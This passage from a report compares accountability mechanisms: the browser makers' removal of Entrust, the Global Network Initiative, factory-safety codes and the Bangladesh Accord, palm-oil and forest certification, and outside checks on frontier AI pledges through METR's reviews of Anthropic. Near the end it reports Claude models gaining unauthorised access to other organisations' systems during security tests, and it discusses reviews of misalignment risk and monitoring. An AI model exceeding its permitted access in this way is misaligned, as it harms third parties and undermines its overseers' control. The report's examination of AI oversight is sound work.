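Entrust delivered the report on time, and members of Mozilla's public mailing list criticized it in detail. One of them compared the new promises with those from 2020 and found several that were almost identical. Entrust had also marked the creation of a "change control board" as complete, which the same critic dismissed as "we made a list of some people". Others objected that Entrust had promised to encourage customers to automate their certificates while apparently charging extra for the tool.

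On 27 June, Google's Chrome team announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that it could no longer justify trusting Entrust, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments. Wilson (2024) announced the same outcome for Firefox on 31 July in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, because Entrust's new commitments were "not meaningfully different" from the ones it had broken. DigiCert, another competitor, noted that Apple stopped trusting certificates that Entrust issued after mid-November. The managers of the Java programming language made a similar change.

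The browser makers tried to spare Entrust's customers. Chrome blocked only certificates whose log timestamps fell after 11 November 2024, so older ones worked until they expired. Because the timestamps come from the logs, a certificate authority can't avoid the cutoff by backdating a certificate. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) reported that Google had first planned this method for a small European authority. Firefox relied on the date in the certificate itself, according to SSLMate, a company that sells certificates. SSLMate still found the change more disruptive than the browser makers had intended.

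Entrust kept some of its role by arranging to check certificate applicants on behalf of SSL.com, an authority that browsers still trusted and that would be responsible for any mistakes. In January 2025, Sectigo announced it was buying Entrust's public certificate business. The price was not public, so the size of Entrust's loss is unknown. Entrust survived because it also sells other security products, but it could not continue as an independent authority for public websites.

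Ristić described most of the faults as small technical problems that a standard automated check would have caught. The penalty was severe for the missing link alone, but much easier to justify as a response to four years of broken promises, which anyone could read about on Bugzilla.

### Who checks the browser makers?

Google's decision mattered most, because Chrome has about two-thirds of the browser market. Google announced it while Mozilla was still reviewing Entrust's report in public. Even if Mozilla had reached the opposite conclusion a month later, Entrust could not have sold certificates to any business that wanted Chrome users as customers.

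This gives a few companies a lot of power, and they answer to few others for how they use it. Google runs its own certificate authority, so it judges companies that compete with part of its business. An authority that thinks a browser maker has treated it unfairly has no arbitrators to appeal to, as it would in a dispute with ICANN. It could sue, perhaps under competition law, but it might lose its customers long before a court ruled.

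A small version of this objection came up in the discussion of Entrust's report. Someone suggested that Mozilla should forbid certificate authorities from charging extra for automation, and another replied that this would be "fiddling with the market". A third argued that an authority's main responsibility is to web users, and that a company uncomfortable with this should choose another business. A fourth doubted that shareholders or the law would accept this.

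The European Union has tried to limit the browser makers' discretion. A law adopted in 2024 requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from authorities that member states have approved. Hundreds of security researchers had warned that a government could use such a rule to force an unsafe authority on everyone. The final text lets browser makers take precautionary measures over well-founded security concerns, but they must notify regulators.

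In Entrust's case, the public evidence made it harder for the browser makers to abuse their power. Google based its decision on incidents that Entrust had reported or acknowledged, and Mozilla reached the same conclusion after a discussion that anyone could join. A weaker case against a competitor would have been much harder to defend. But this protection depends on outsiders having the time and skill to read the evidence, and on the browser makers caring what those outsiders think.

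### The Global Network Initiative

Technology companies founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison a journalist, Shi Tao, and Google had launched a censored search engine in China. Members of the US Congress were threatening to legislate. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo agreed to principles for dealing with governments that demand users' data or want material removed. For example, a company should insist on a proper legal order and interpret it narrowly.

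GNI members check on one another through periodic assessments, roughly every two or three years. Each company chooses and pays an assessor from a list approved by GNI. The assessor reviews the company's policies, interviews its staff and examines a selection of real cases, such as an order to block a page or hand over a customer's messages. The assessor's report goes to GNI's board, where companies sit alongside the other groups. The board can question the company before voting on whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the principles and is improving over time.

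GNI publishes only a summary of each round, with the board's conclusions and some examples, but not the assessors' full reports. Every company passed in the first three rounds, the last of which covered eleven companies and ended in 2020. "Good faith" and "improvement" are lenient standards, and an outsider can't tell from the summaries whether any company came close to failing.

Confidentiality has advantages. A company might show an assessor how it resisted a demand from a dangerous government, but publishing the details could endanger its local staff. Campaigners on the board can also press executives about mistakes that the executives would never discuss in public. AI developers make similar arguments when they give safety testers access in confidence.

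The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, took part in GNI from the start. In June 2013 Snowden's documents revealed that the US National Security Agency was obtaining data from several large technology companies, including GNI members, under secret orders. The companies could not legally discuss those orders, even with GNI's assessors.

EFF resigned that October because it could no longer put its name to a process when it did not know what governments had forced the members to do. It also doubted that any audit, however independent, would uncover the damage a government could do in secret. EFF did not accuse the companies of deceiving GNI, and it acknowledged that many people who worked there disliked the surveillance. In the report on its first assessments, published the following January, GNI acknowledged that secrecy laws had prevented assessors from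 examining secret government requests.

Other human rights groups stayed. They could argue that GNI still helped with the many demands that aren't secret, and that leaving would only give it one fewer critic. But EFF had identified a problem that better assessors couldn't fix. Assessors were least able to see the most intrusive demands, so a company could pass without anyone having examined how it handled them.

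### Where the power came from

The .africa ruling depended on contract, in the broad sense that ICANN had bound itself to its bylaws and to arbitration. ICANN probably complied quickly partly for the sake of its reputation, since it wanted to show that it could do without American oversight.

ICANN's power over registrars also comes from contracts, but registrars take those contracts seriously because they depend on ICANN technically and can't sell .com names without its accreditation. In the .org case, a contract gave ICANN the right to refuse, and campaigners and California's attorney general pressed it to use that right. The attorney general had ordinary legal authority over ICANN as a California nonprofit, so ICANN is less of an exception to national law than it may seem.

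Browser makers could remove Entrust because its certificates depended on their browsers' trust, and public evidence gave them grounds to do so. Both conditions already existed in 2020, when the browser makers accepted Entrust's promises. Four years later, they could compare Entrust's conduct with those specific promises. Frontier AI developers also make promises, but no equivalent of the browser makers can cut them off from their users.

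GNI had good access to some evidence but could show little of it to the public, and it could punish a company that misbehaved only by damaging the company's reputation. A member that left might face bad publicity, but its products would still work. When EFF lost confidence in the assessments, its strongest option was to leave.

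## Why have some supply-chain codes worked and others failed?

Unlike the Global Network Initiative, a clothing brand can stop buying from factories that reject its rules. Most brands own few of the factories that make their goods. A German retailer has no right to inspect a building in Karachi and no power to prosecute its owner, but it can refuse to place orders there unless the owner accepts its conditions. Since the 1990s, brands have used this power to set rules for workplaces around the world. In Pakistan, one system for applying these rules certified a factory three weeks before a fire killed more than 250 people there. In Bangladesh, another has got factory owners to correct more than 100,000 safety hazards.

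### How a code reaches a factory

The brand writes a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours, pay and fire exits, and makes it a term of the purchase contract. The supplier agrees to follow the code and to let inspectors in. An auditor, often from an outside firm, then visits the factory and lists the violations, which the supplier must correct or risk losing its orders. Thousands of multinational companies monitor suppliers this way, including every American company in the Fortune 500, according to *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016).

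The contract gives the brand an authority over the supplier that the law does not, but the brand must be willing to use it. It may read a bad report and keep ordering because the supplier is cheap. The factory owner may also be unable to pay for a new staircase, particularly if the brand has bargained the price down. MSI Integrity looked at eight prominent supply-chain initiatives and found that only two explicitly recognised the need for brands to buy responsibly, while the others put the burden on the factory.

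In *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) describe codes and monitoring as arrangements companies set up to protect their reputations, and consider it unclear whether these can raise labour standards. A brand with that motive needs to show that it checked its suppliers, and a fairly superficial check is enough for that, at least until something goes wrong.

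### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire swept through the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of the workers, according to Short and colleagues. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case* reports that the factory had received a certificate on 20 August under SA8000, a standard for decent working conditions that requires a safe and healthy workplace.

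Several organisations were connected to the building, and each could say that another was responsible, much as Bovens described in his "problem of many hands". Social Accountability International, an American nonprofit, wrote SA8000, and a related body accredited the companies that issue certificates. Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012) identified RINA, a certification company from Genoa, as the issuer in this case. The main buyer was the German discount retailer KiK.

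RINA maintained that the factory complied with the standard when RINA audited it in July, about two months before the fire. It said that photographs taken afterwards showed substantially different conditions. Such a change is plausible for the locked exits, since a manager can unlock a door for a visitor, but less so for the barred windows. Even if RINA was right, a standard gives workers little protection if a factory can meet it during an audit and fatally break it two months later.

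In September 2020, a court in Karachi concluded that the fire was arson. It sentenced two former political party workers to death and four of the factory's gatekeepers to life in prison, but did not sentence the owners. The verdict means the auditors had no part in starting the fire, but it doesn't explain why so many people couldn't get out. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* argued that neither the owners nor KiK had an incentive to improve safety, because the factory already had its certificate. If so, the workers might have been better off without the certificate, since KiK would then have had less reason to assume that the building was safe.

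The families had trouble holding any of these companies to account. KiK agreed in 2016 to pay about $5 million in compensation, but a German court later dismissed a lawsuit against it because the claimants had sued too late. In September 2018, eight organisations complained about RINA to the contact point in Italy's economic ministry for complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. They alleged that RINA and its subcontractor had failed to detect safety and labour abuses, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO coalition files OECD complaint with Italian NCP against auditor RINA* (2018). Such contact points can offer mediation but can't award damages.

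### What auditors write down

Short and colleagues had much better evidence of how well ordinary audits work than one disaster can provide. One of the world's largest social auditing firms gave them its records on condition that they didn't name it. They analysed 16,795 audits carried out between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Most of the factories made clothes, accessories, electronics or toys.

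Nobody knew how many violations each factory really had, so the researchers compared different audits of the same factory. They also allowed for factors such as the year, the number of auditors and how many times the factory had already been audited. The firm assigned its staff mainly by language and availability, and made sure each team had a qualified leader. If one kind of team still recorded more violations than another, the difference probably came from the auditors.

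Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer. Returning auditors may look for the same problems as last time, or they may have become friendly with the managers. Auditors also recorded 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. An experiment with pollution auditors in India gives firmer evidence on the effect of who pays.

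Training mattered more than formal education. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the firm's courses would record about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Having a team member with a graduate degree made no clear difference to the number recorded. More experienced teams also recorded more violations, though each extra year of experience added less than the one before.

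All-female audit teams recorded about 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7% more. The study can't establish why. In interviews, auditors said most factory workers were women, who tended to speak more openly to other women, while most managers were men, who could find it harder to open up to a woman. That would favour mixed teams, but the difference between mixed and all-female teams was too small to draw conclusions from.

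Each of these effects is modest. If they add up, a well-trained, mixed-gender team of newcomers paid by the brand might record about two more violations than a poorly trained, all-male team with a returning member, paid by the supplier. But those two violations could be important. A locked exit and an unmarked aisle each count as one violation in the records, so a brand that looks only at the total wouldn't know which its supplier had.

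More encouragingly, the records also show fewer violations at each successive audit. On average, a factory's second audit found nearly one fewer violation than its first, the third found 1.3 fewer than the second, and the fourth found 0.6 fewer than the third. Some of this must be real improvement, although managers may also have learned what to hide. Audits also found fewer violations as a factory's country became richer or its press became freer. Codes may work better where local journalists can also look into factory safety.

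Brands could act on much of this at little cost by insisting on trained auditors and changing the team regularly. But the researchers interviewed managers at several auditing firms and found that very few clients tried to influence who was on the team. Some managers liked to send the same auditor back because someone who already knew the factory could finish faster.

### An agreement that unions could enforce

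On 24 April 2013, the eight-storey Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed on the garment workers inside. Cracks had appeared in the walls the day before. Workers raised the alarm but were told the building was safe, according to *Thirteen years on* (2026) by IndustriALL, a global federation of unions. IndustriALL puts the death toll at 1,134.

Public anger fell mostly on the Western retailers whose suppliers had used the building. Within weeks, 43 brands from 13 countries had signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with the global union federations IndustriALL and UNI. Signing was voluntary, but brands that signed were then bound by a contract with the unions.

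Under the Accord, independent engineers inspect each factory, publish what they find and set deadlines for repairs. The brand must require its supplier to meet the deadlines, and must also negotiate prices or other terms that make the work affordable. If the supplier still refuses after warnings, the brand and all the other signatories must stop buying from it, so it can't switch to selling to another signatory. Workers may refuse to enter a dangerous building, and they keep their income while it is closed for repairs.

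The unions can also act against a brand that doesn't meet its obligations. They first take the dispute to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union seats. If that fails, they can go to arbitration, and a court in the brand's own country can enforce the result. This closes much of the reach gap, because the unions' contract with a European retailer gives Bangladeshi workers a way to hold it to account even if Bangladeshi courts have no power over it.

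The Accord also deals with the outcome gap better than most pledges do. A brand can't guarantee the safety of a building it doesn't own, but it can promise to press the owner to make it safe, help with the cost and leave if the owner refuses, and an arbitrator can decide whether it did so. AI companies that promise to benefit humanity could likewise restate that promise as steps they control.

### Two claims in The Hague

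IndustriALL and UNI brought their first arbitration claims in 2016, against two global fashion brands. They argued that the brands had neither made suppliers remove hazards by the deadlines nor ensured that the factories could afford the work. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which administered the cases, kept the brands' names confidential.

The brands objected that the tribunal had no jurisdiction and that the claims were inadmissible. The tribunal rejected these objections on 4 September 2017, the Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2017) reported. Both brands settled before a final ruling, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*. The tribunal closed both cases in July 2018.

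In the second settlement, the brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and another $300,000 into a fund that supports the unions' work on pay and conditions. IndustriALL called it one of the largest payments a brand had made to remedy dangers in its supply chain. The repair money averages about $13,000 a factory, a small part of what major structural work costs. The first settlement also provided money for repairs, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*.

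Because the cases settled, the tribunal never decided how hard a brand must push its suppliers or how much it must pay towards repairs. Confidentiality protected the two brands from bad publicity, which is often the only penalty for breaking a voluntary code. An American law firm worked for the unions for free, and other complainants might not be able to afford a similar case.

Even so, two companies paid for repairs to buildings they didn't own, in a country where they might never have been taken to court. Nobody could bring a similar claim under the Seoul commitments, even with free lawyers, because the AI companies made their promises to no one in particular.

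### What the engineers found

The RMG Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body, has carried out the inspections since June 2020. Its reports are much more specific than anything ICoCA or the Global Network Initiative publishes. The council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 1,766 factories as of 31 March 2026. Engineers had found 154,743 fire, electrical and structural hazards and confirmed that factories had corrected 80% of them, though the rate varied widely.

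| Hazard | Factories concerned | Findings | Engineers confirmed as corrected | Corrected or ready for checking, including factories' own reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape routes | 1,700 | 25,036 | 74% | 89% |
| Fire alarms and detectors | 1,698 | 3,329 | 54% | 64% |
| Sprinklers and other fire suppression | 1,389 | 2,872 | 52% | 61% |
| Strengthening the structure | 1,689 | 12,221 | 73% | 79% |
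| Boilers (counted separately) | 1,241 | 19,589 | 7% | 72% |

Factories had corrected 92% of electrical hazards but only about half of the problems with alarms and sprinklers, probably because rewiring a panel is cheaper than installing a sprinkler system. Engineers began routine follow-up inspections of boilers only in June 2025, so the boiler figure is less alarming than it looks. They gave priority to 531 boilers with critical defects, none of which was still running unrepaired. Factories had repaired 59% of them, shut down 26% temporarily and shut down 15% for good.

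The last two columns of the table help show why inspection matters. Factories reported that they had dealt with 89% of the problems with escape routes, but engineers had confirmed only 74%. Much of the gap may come from a backlog of inspections. A system that relied on self-reports, as the Hiroshima questionnaire for AI companies does, would have published the higher number.

The report doesn't give the number of factories that brands have cut off for refusing repairs, so readers can't judge how much of the progress depended on that threat. It also measures hazards, while the purpose of the Accord is to prevent deaths. Not every repair on the list can be credited to the Accord, because the Bangladeshi government and a separate group of mostly American brands were pressing for safer factories in the same years, and some owners would have made repairs anyway.

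It is still reasonable to think that the Accord made a large difference. Engineers have visited the same buildings repeatedly, carrying out more than 48,000 inspections by IndustriALL's count, and anyone can see which kinds of repair are overdue. No earlier code in the industry produced comparable evidence. But in April 2026, thirteen years after Rana Plaza, the secretariat of the International Accord, the current version of the agreement, acknowledged that hundreds of factories still hadn't finished their repairs.

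Workers outside the programme have no such protection. In October 2025, a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Dhaka killed at least 16 people, and locked exits were again to blame. No signatory had listed either building as a supplier. In September 2026, at least nine people died in a gas explosion and fire at Pretty Composite Textiles, north of the capital. According to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026), a spark from an electric supply line near the edge of the site may have ignited the gas.

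### Complaints and the next agreement

Workers in covered factories can complain confidentially or anonymously, and they have filed more than 4,000 complaints about health and safety. Some got their jobs back, and others received maternity pay or compensation for injuries. ICoCA receives far fewer complaints, probably largely because the factories have unions that can tell their members the procedure exists.

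Many complaints concerned wages, contracts or severance pay, which the procedure didn't cover. In November 2025, the International Accord announced it would extend the procedure to these matters, starting with 1,000 factories. By February 2026, it had paused the expansion to allow a slower rollout with selected factories and brands.

Factory owners have gained influence over the programme. They fought the original Accord in the Bangladeshi courts, and the council that replaced its local operation in 2020 gives them board seats alongside brands and unions. Their cooperation probably makes repairs easier to arrange, but they now help run the body that inspects them, much as security companies do at ICoCA.

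By September 2026, 300 brands from 26 countries had signed the International Accord, more than ever before. The Accord counted over 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan, with more than 3.4 million workers. It opened its programme in Pakistan a decade after the Ali Enterprises fire. IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026) reports that more than 100 brands had re-signed that programme when it was renewed in January 2026, but four, including Hugo Boss and the Polish company LPP, said they did not intend to.

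The framework renews automatically for another three years, but the Bangladesh agreement runs only until 31 December 2026. In April, brands and unions were preparing to negotiate a new one. IndustriALL wanted it to cover more and worried that brands would use the talks to weaken it. A contract is stronger than a pledge while it lasts, but unions have to secure a new one every few years as memory of Rana Plaza fades.

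### How suspension hurt IOI

Palm oil is used in products from chocolate to cosmetics, and growers have cleared large areas of forest in South-East Asia to produce it. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) brings together growers, manufacturers and campaign groups, and certifies growers that meet its standard. IOI, a large Malaysian grower and trader, was one of its founding members.

In March 2016, a complaints panel recommended suspending IOI because its Indonesian subsidiaries had infringed the standard. The board agreed and suspended the whole group's certification from 1 April, according to RSPO's *Suspension of IOI Group’s Certification* (2016). RepRisk, a company that analyses business risks, explains that the breaches concerned compliance with the law and the development of new plantations. The suspension was IOI's second in five years.

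IOI lost 26 corporate customers in four months, including Unilever, Nestlé and Mars, according to FoodNavigator's *IOI starts long journey to win back major customers* (2016). Moody's, the credit rating agency, considered a downgrade. IOI sued the RSPO in Zurich, complaining of "significant disruption" to its business, but customers and activists criticized the lawsuit and IOI soon withdrew it. IOI volunteered to adopt a stricter RSPO standard, as reported in The Sun's *Palm plantations shaken by the green body they helped create*.

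The RSPO could not make Unilever or Mars stop buying from IOI, but both companies had told their customers that they would buy certified oil, and IOI's oil was no longer certified. The RSPO's suspension therefore did much more damage to IOI than an ICoCA suspension would do to a security company whose clients ignore membership.

To have its suspension lifted, IOI had to produce a plan to repair the damage and start carrying it out. The RSPO lifted the suspension on 8 August, barely four months after it began. Its *Update on the status of IOI Group's certification* (2016) said the company had met the conditions. The RSPO later said it had based the decision on "initial progress". Campaigners thought it should have waited for results. In Eco-Business' *Green groups slam RSPO restoration of IOI’s certification*, Deborah Lapidus of the Center for International Policy called it naive to trust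 a company that had broken virtually every commitment it had made.

After the RSPO's penalty on IOI ended, Nestlé, Kellogg, Mars, Hershey, Johnson & Johnson and Reckitt Benckiser all said they had no immediate plans to buy from the company again, according to Reuters' *Palm oil buyers hold off mending ties with Malaysia plantation giant*. Customers could decide for themselves when IOI had done enough.

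The suspension clearly changed IOI's promises and made the company start work on a plan. It is much harder to say whether the suspension changed what happened on the plantations, because progress in the first four months can't show whether IOI kept going once the pressure eased. An earlier suspension had not prevented the violations that led to this one.

### The Forest Stewardship Council and Asia Pulp and Paper

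The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) puts its label on wood and paper from forests that meet its standards. In October 2007 it cut all ties with Asia Pulp and Paper (APP), one of the world's largest paper producers, citing public information that the company "was involved in destructive forestry practices". This penalty, the FSC's strongest, covers a whole corporate group, so a company can't keep the label for its best forests while it destroys others.

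APP lost the FSC label and the buyers who insisted on it. But it remained a very large company, with big markets in Asia and access to a rival certification scheme, PEFC. APP took more than sixteen years to reach an agreement with the FSC on how to return. IOI started making concessions within weeks, probably because so many of its important customers left at once.

Under the agreement, signed in May 2024, APP must remedy environmental and social harm in Indonesia and China. Its companies can apply for certification only after the work is complete and verified, according to FSC's *Asia Pulp and Paper (APP)*. This condition is much stricter than the one the RSPO set for IOI, but APP's only reward for the early stages is the prospect of a label it has done without since 2007.

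The FSC has also struggled to decide which companies belong to APP. In ICIJ's *NGOs call for Forest Stewardship Council to cut ties*, campaigners called APP and Paper Excellence, a Canadian company with FSC certificates, "two sides of the same coin". In January 2025 Jackson Wijaya, who owned Paper Excellence's successor, Domtar, also took control of APP. The FSC suspended the remedy process and commissioned a legal review of the change in ownership.

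FSC (2025) announced in July that the process would resume, and stressed that the suspension had nothing to do with APP's performance. At a June meeting in Jakarta, local people and other participants had asked for faster restoration of the damaged forests, according to FSC's *Stakeholders call for scaled up and accelerated remedy*. Activists said that resuming was premature and broke the FSC's own policies, according to Eco-Business' *Forest Stewardship Council lifts suspension of Asia Pulp & Paper harms remedy process*.

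Their objection has some merit. If Wijaya controls both companies, the rule against certifying any part of an expelled group should apply to the Canadian mills too, and the FSC would have to withdraw the mills' certificates. That might punish mills with good practices, but ignoring the connection would let an expelled company's owner keep using the FSC label through another business.

Whether APP's conduct has changed is disputed. It promised in 2013 to stop clearing natural forest, after years of campaigning by Greenpeace and the loss of several large customers. But the campaign group Rainforest Action Network alleges in *Forest Stewardship Council Risks Reputation by Lifting Suspension* that APP's operations still harm Indigenous communities and fuel fires on peatland. An expelled company no longer has to let the FSC's auditors in, so for most of the time since 2013 the public had to rely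 on campaigners and APP itself for information.

### Forty initiatives compared

MSI Integrity studied forty initiatives, including the RSPO, the FSC, Social Accountability International, ICoCA and the Global Network Initiative, and its criticism is broader than these individual cases could support. Almost a third of the initiatives had no grievance mechanism. They usually told members to set up their own, without adequate standards for how to do so. Someone with a complaint against a company might therefore be able to take it only to that company.

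The other 27 had a mechanism, but only seven disclosed the outcomes of particular complaints, and only four published how many complaints they had received or resolved. Only ten gave information in a language other than English on how to complain, and six formally offered complainants help, such as an advocate. By these standards, ICoCA's brief annual totals are better than average.

Monitoring was weak as well. Most initiatives didn't require unannounced audits. Eighteen had the power to discipline members, but only eleven of them published a list of those they had suspended or expelled. MSI Integrity also reviewed the monitoring procedures of the ten oldest and ten newest initiatives. None dealt with all the obstacles to reporting abuse, such as the risk of retaliation or the lack of an independent interpreter.

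MSI Integrity thought these faults arose because the affected populations had little power in the initiatives. Only 13% of the initiatives that disclosed who governed them gave seats to people from those populations, and none gave them a majority. Campaign groups were supposed to represent them, but had less money than the companies and usually needed the companies' votes to change anything. An initiative could do some good while its members wanted to improve, but little if they stopped wanting to. MSI Integrity concluded that people should not rely on such bodies to protect human rights, and that governments should treat the existence of one as a sign that they need to legislate.

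This conclusion rests mainly on rules, procedures and interviews. MSI Integrity found little evidence about what happened to workers and communities, partly because the initiatives had rarely studied it. Only five of the twenty oldest had directly measured their effects on them in the previous five years. Weak rules make abuse easier to miss, but we can't tell from the rules how much abuse there would have been without the initiative.

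Defenders replied that it was too early to give up. A response in the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs* observed that the Covid-19 pandemic and the protests over racial equality had exposed fatal weaknesses in national as well as global governance, so governments were not obviously ready to take over. Accountability Counsel's *Multi-stakeholder initiatives hollow without effective grievance redress mechanisms* accepted the findings on complaints but presented them as a reason for reform.

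The two sides are closer than the title *Not Fit-for-Purpose* suggests. MSI Integrity thought these initiatives could sometimes help shape better laws. It wanted them to work alongside regulation and warned against treating law as a cure for everything. The defenders are right that a flawed initiative may be the only check while a government hesitates. But the government can use the initiative as an excuse to delay further, and the companies involved have strong reason to encourage that delay.

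MSI Integrity saw more promise in agreements that workers design and can legally enforce. The Accord, which is not among the forty, comes close to this model. It had advantages that would be hard to reproduce in most industries, including organised unions, a few powerful buyers and a disaster that no brand could explain away. It also binds only the brands that sign. Hugo Boss and LPP can still buy clothes in Pakistan, where the unions have no contract to enforce against them.

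## Could outsiders check whether a frontier AI pledge is kept?

A few AI promises are about as easy for outsiders to check as factory safety is under the Accord in Bangladesh, where an inspecting engineer can see whether the emergency exits open, and an owner who refuses her entry risks losing his orders. Most AI promises concern models and records that only the company holds, and outsiders usually see those at the company's invitation.

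### What a checker would need

The promises in the Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, call for quite different kinds of evidence.

| Seoul promise | What a checker needs | Who can usually check it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | A web browser | Anyone |
| Assess whether a model has crossed a risk threshold | The model, ideally without its safeguards | Testers whom the company admits |
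| Protect unreleased model weights | Security records, or permission to attempt a break-in | Staff and invited reviewers |
| Assess risks before and during training, "as appropriate" | Test results for models the public has never seen | Staff and invited reviewers |
| Stop if safeguards can't keep risks below the threshold | Risk assessments, training logs and records of the decision | Staff and invited reviewers |

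Campaigners could establish without Mistral's help that it had published no framework. Scores based on public documents can't go much further, since they show that a company has described a safeguard but not that the safeguard works.

Outsiders need access to a model to check whether it has crossed a threshold. If a company reports that its model can't help a beginner make a biological weapon, an outside biologist could try the company's test tasks on the public version. But that version would refuse many of them, and a refusal shows only that the filters work. To find out what the model can do, the biologist needs a version without filters, which the company has good reason not to share widely.

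Testing a model won't show who can copy its weights. The researchers who scored the White House commitments couldn't tell whether Google had a programme to catch employees stealing model weights. A reviewer with access to Google's security staff and records could probably find out in a day or two.

Outsiders cannot see unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a model can already be helping to build its successor inside a laboratory while the public record still ends with the previous generation. A decision not to pause may also leave no public trace. To check such a decision, a reviewer would need the threshold as it stood that day, the test results the company had by then, and some record of who approved going ahead. The records might also show that nobody had raised the question of pausing.

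### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk claims several times in 2026, and these reviews provide the fullest public record of what invited outsiders can find. METR publishes its reviews, whereas ICoCA gave its detailed report on the North Mara mine only to the companies involved.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the claim but not with Anthropic's argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it was persuaded that the risk was very low by later evidence, including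 its own tests of the model.

The October review covered misalignment, the danger that models act against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, as Anthropic maintained, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

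Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions. However, they were judging Anthropic's own account of its safety and had no way to check that account.

METR had much better access for its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, published on 5 November. The assessment is relevant to the company's promises because Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold for research acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and saw internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

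Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other analyses of the same scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

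In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public report had described the speed-up from AI as large but short of a doubling. Brinsa explains that in the private version, Anthropic also thought it plausible that the true speed-up was more than twofold. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

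Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. It is not publicly known whether METR's findings influenced that decision.

### What Anthropic withheld

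Anthropic alone decided what to redact from the November assessment. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

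METR also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottlenecks matter because they affect whether the acceleration will continue. METR found no clear obstacle to further acceleration, but the public can't see the analysis behind that finding.

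METR couldn't establish some things even in private. It worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. Most of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, so METR was unsure how much the gains would matter in messier work.

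METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates compute, which METR has not verified. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor such figures.

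### Scrutiny by consent

Voluntary scrutiny has produced some results, in one case before the reviewers had read the evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The tests should have been sealed off from the internet, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

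Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and they have too many friendships with people at AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to such people and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. One member of the November team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work, but an accounting firm would have to be much stricter about conflicts of interest.

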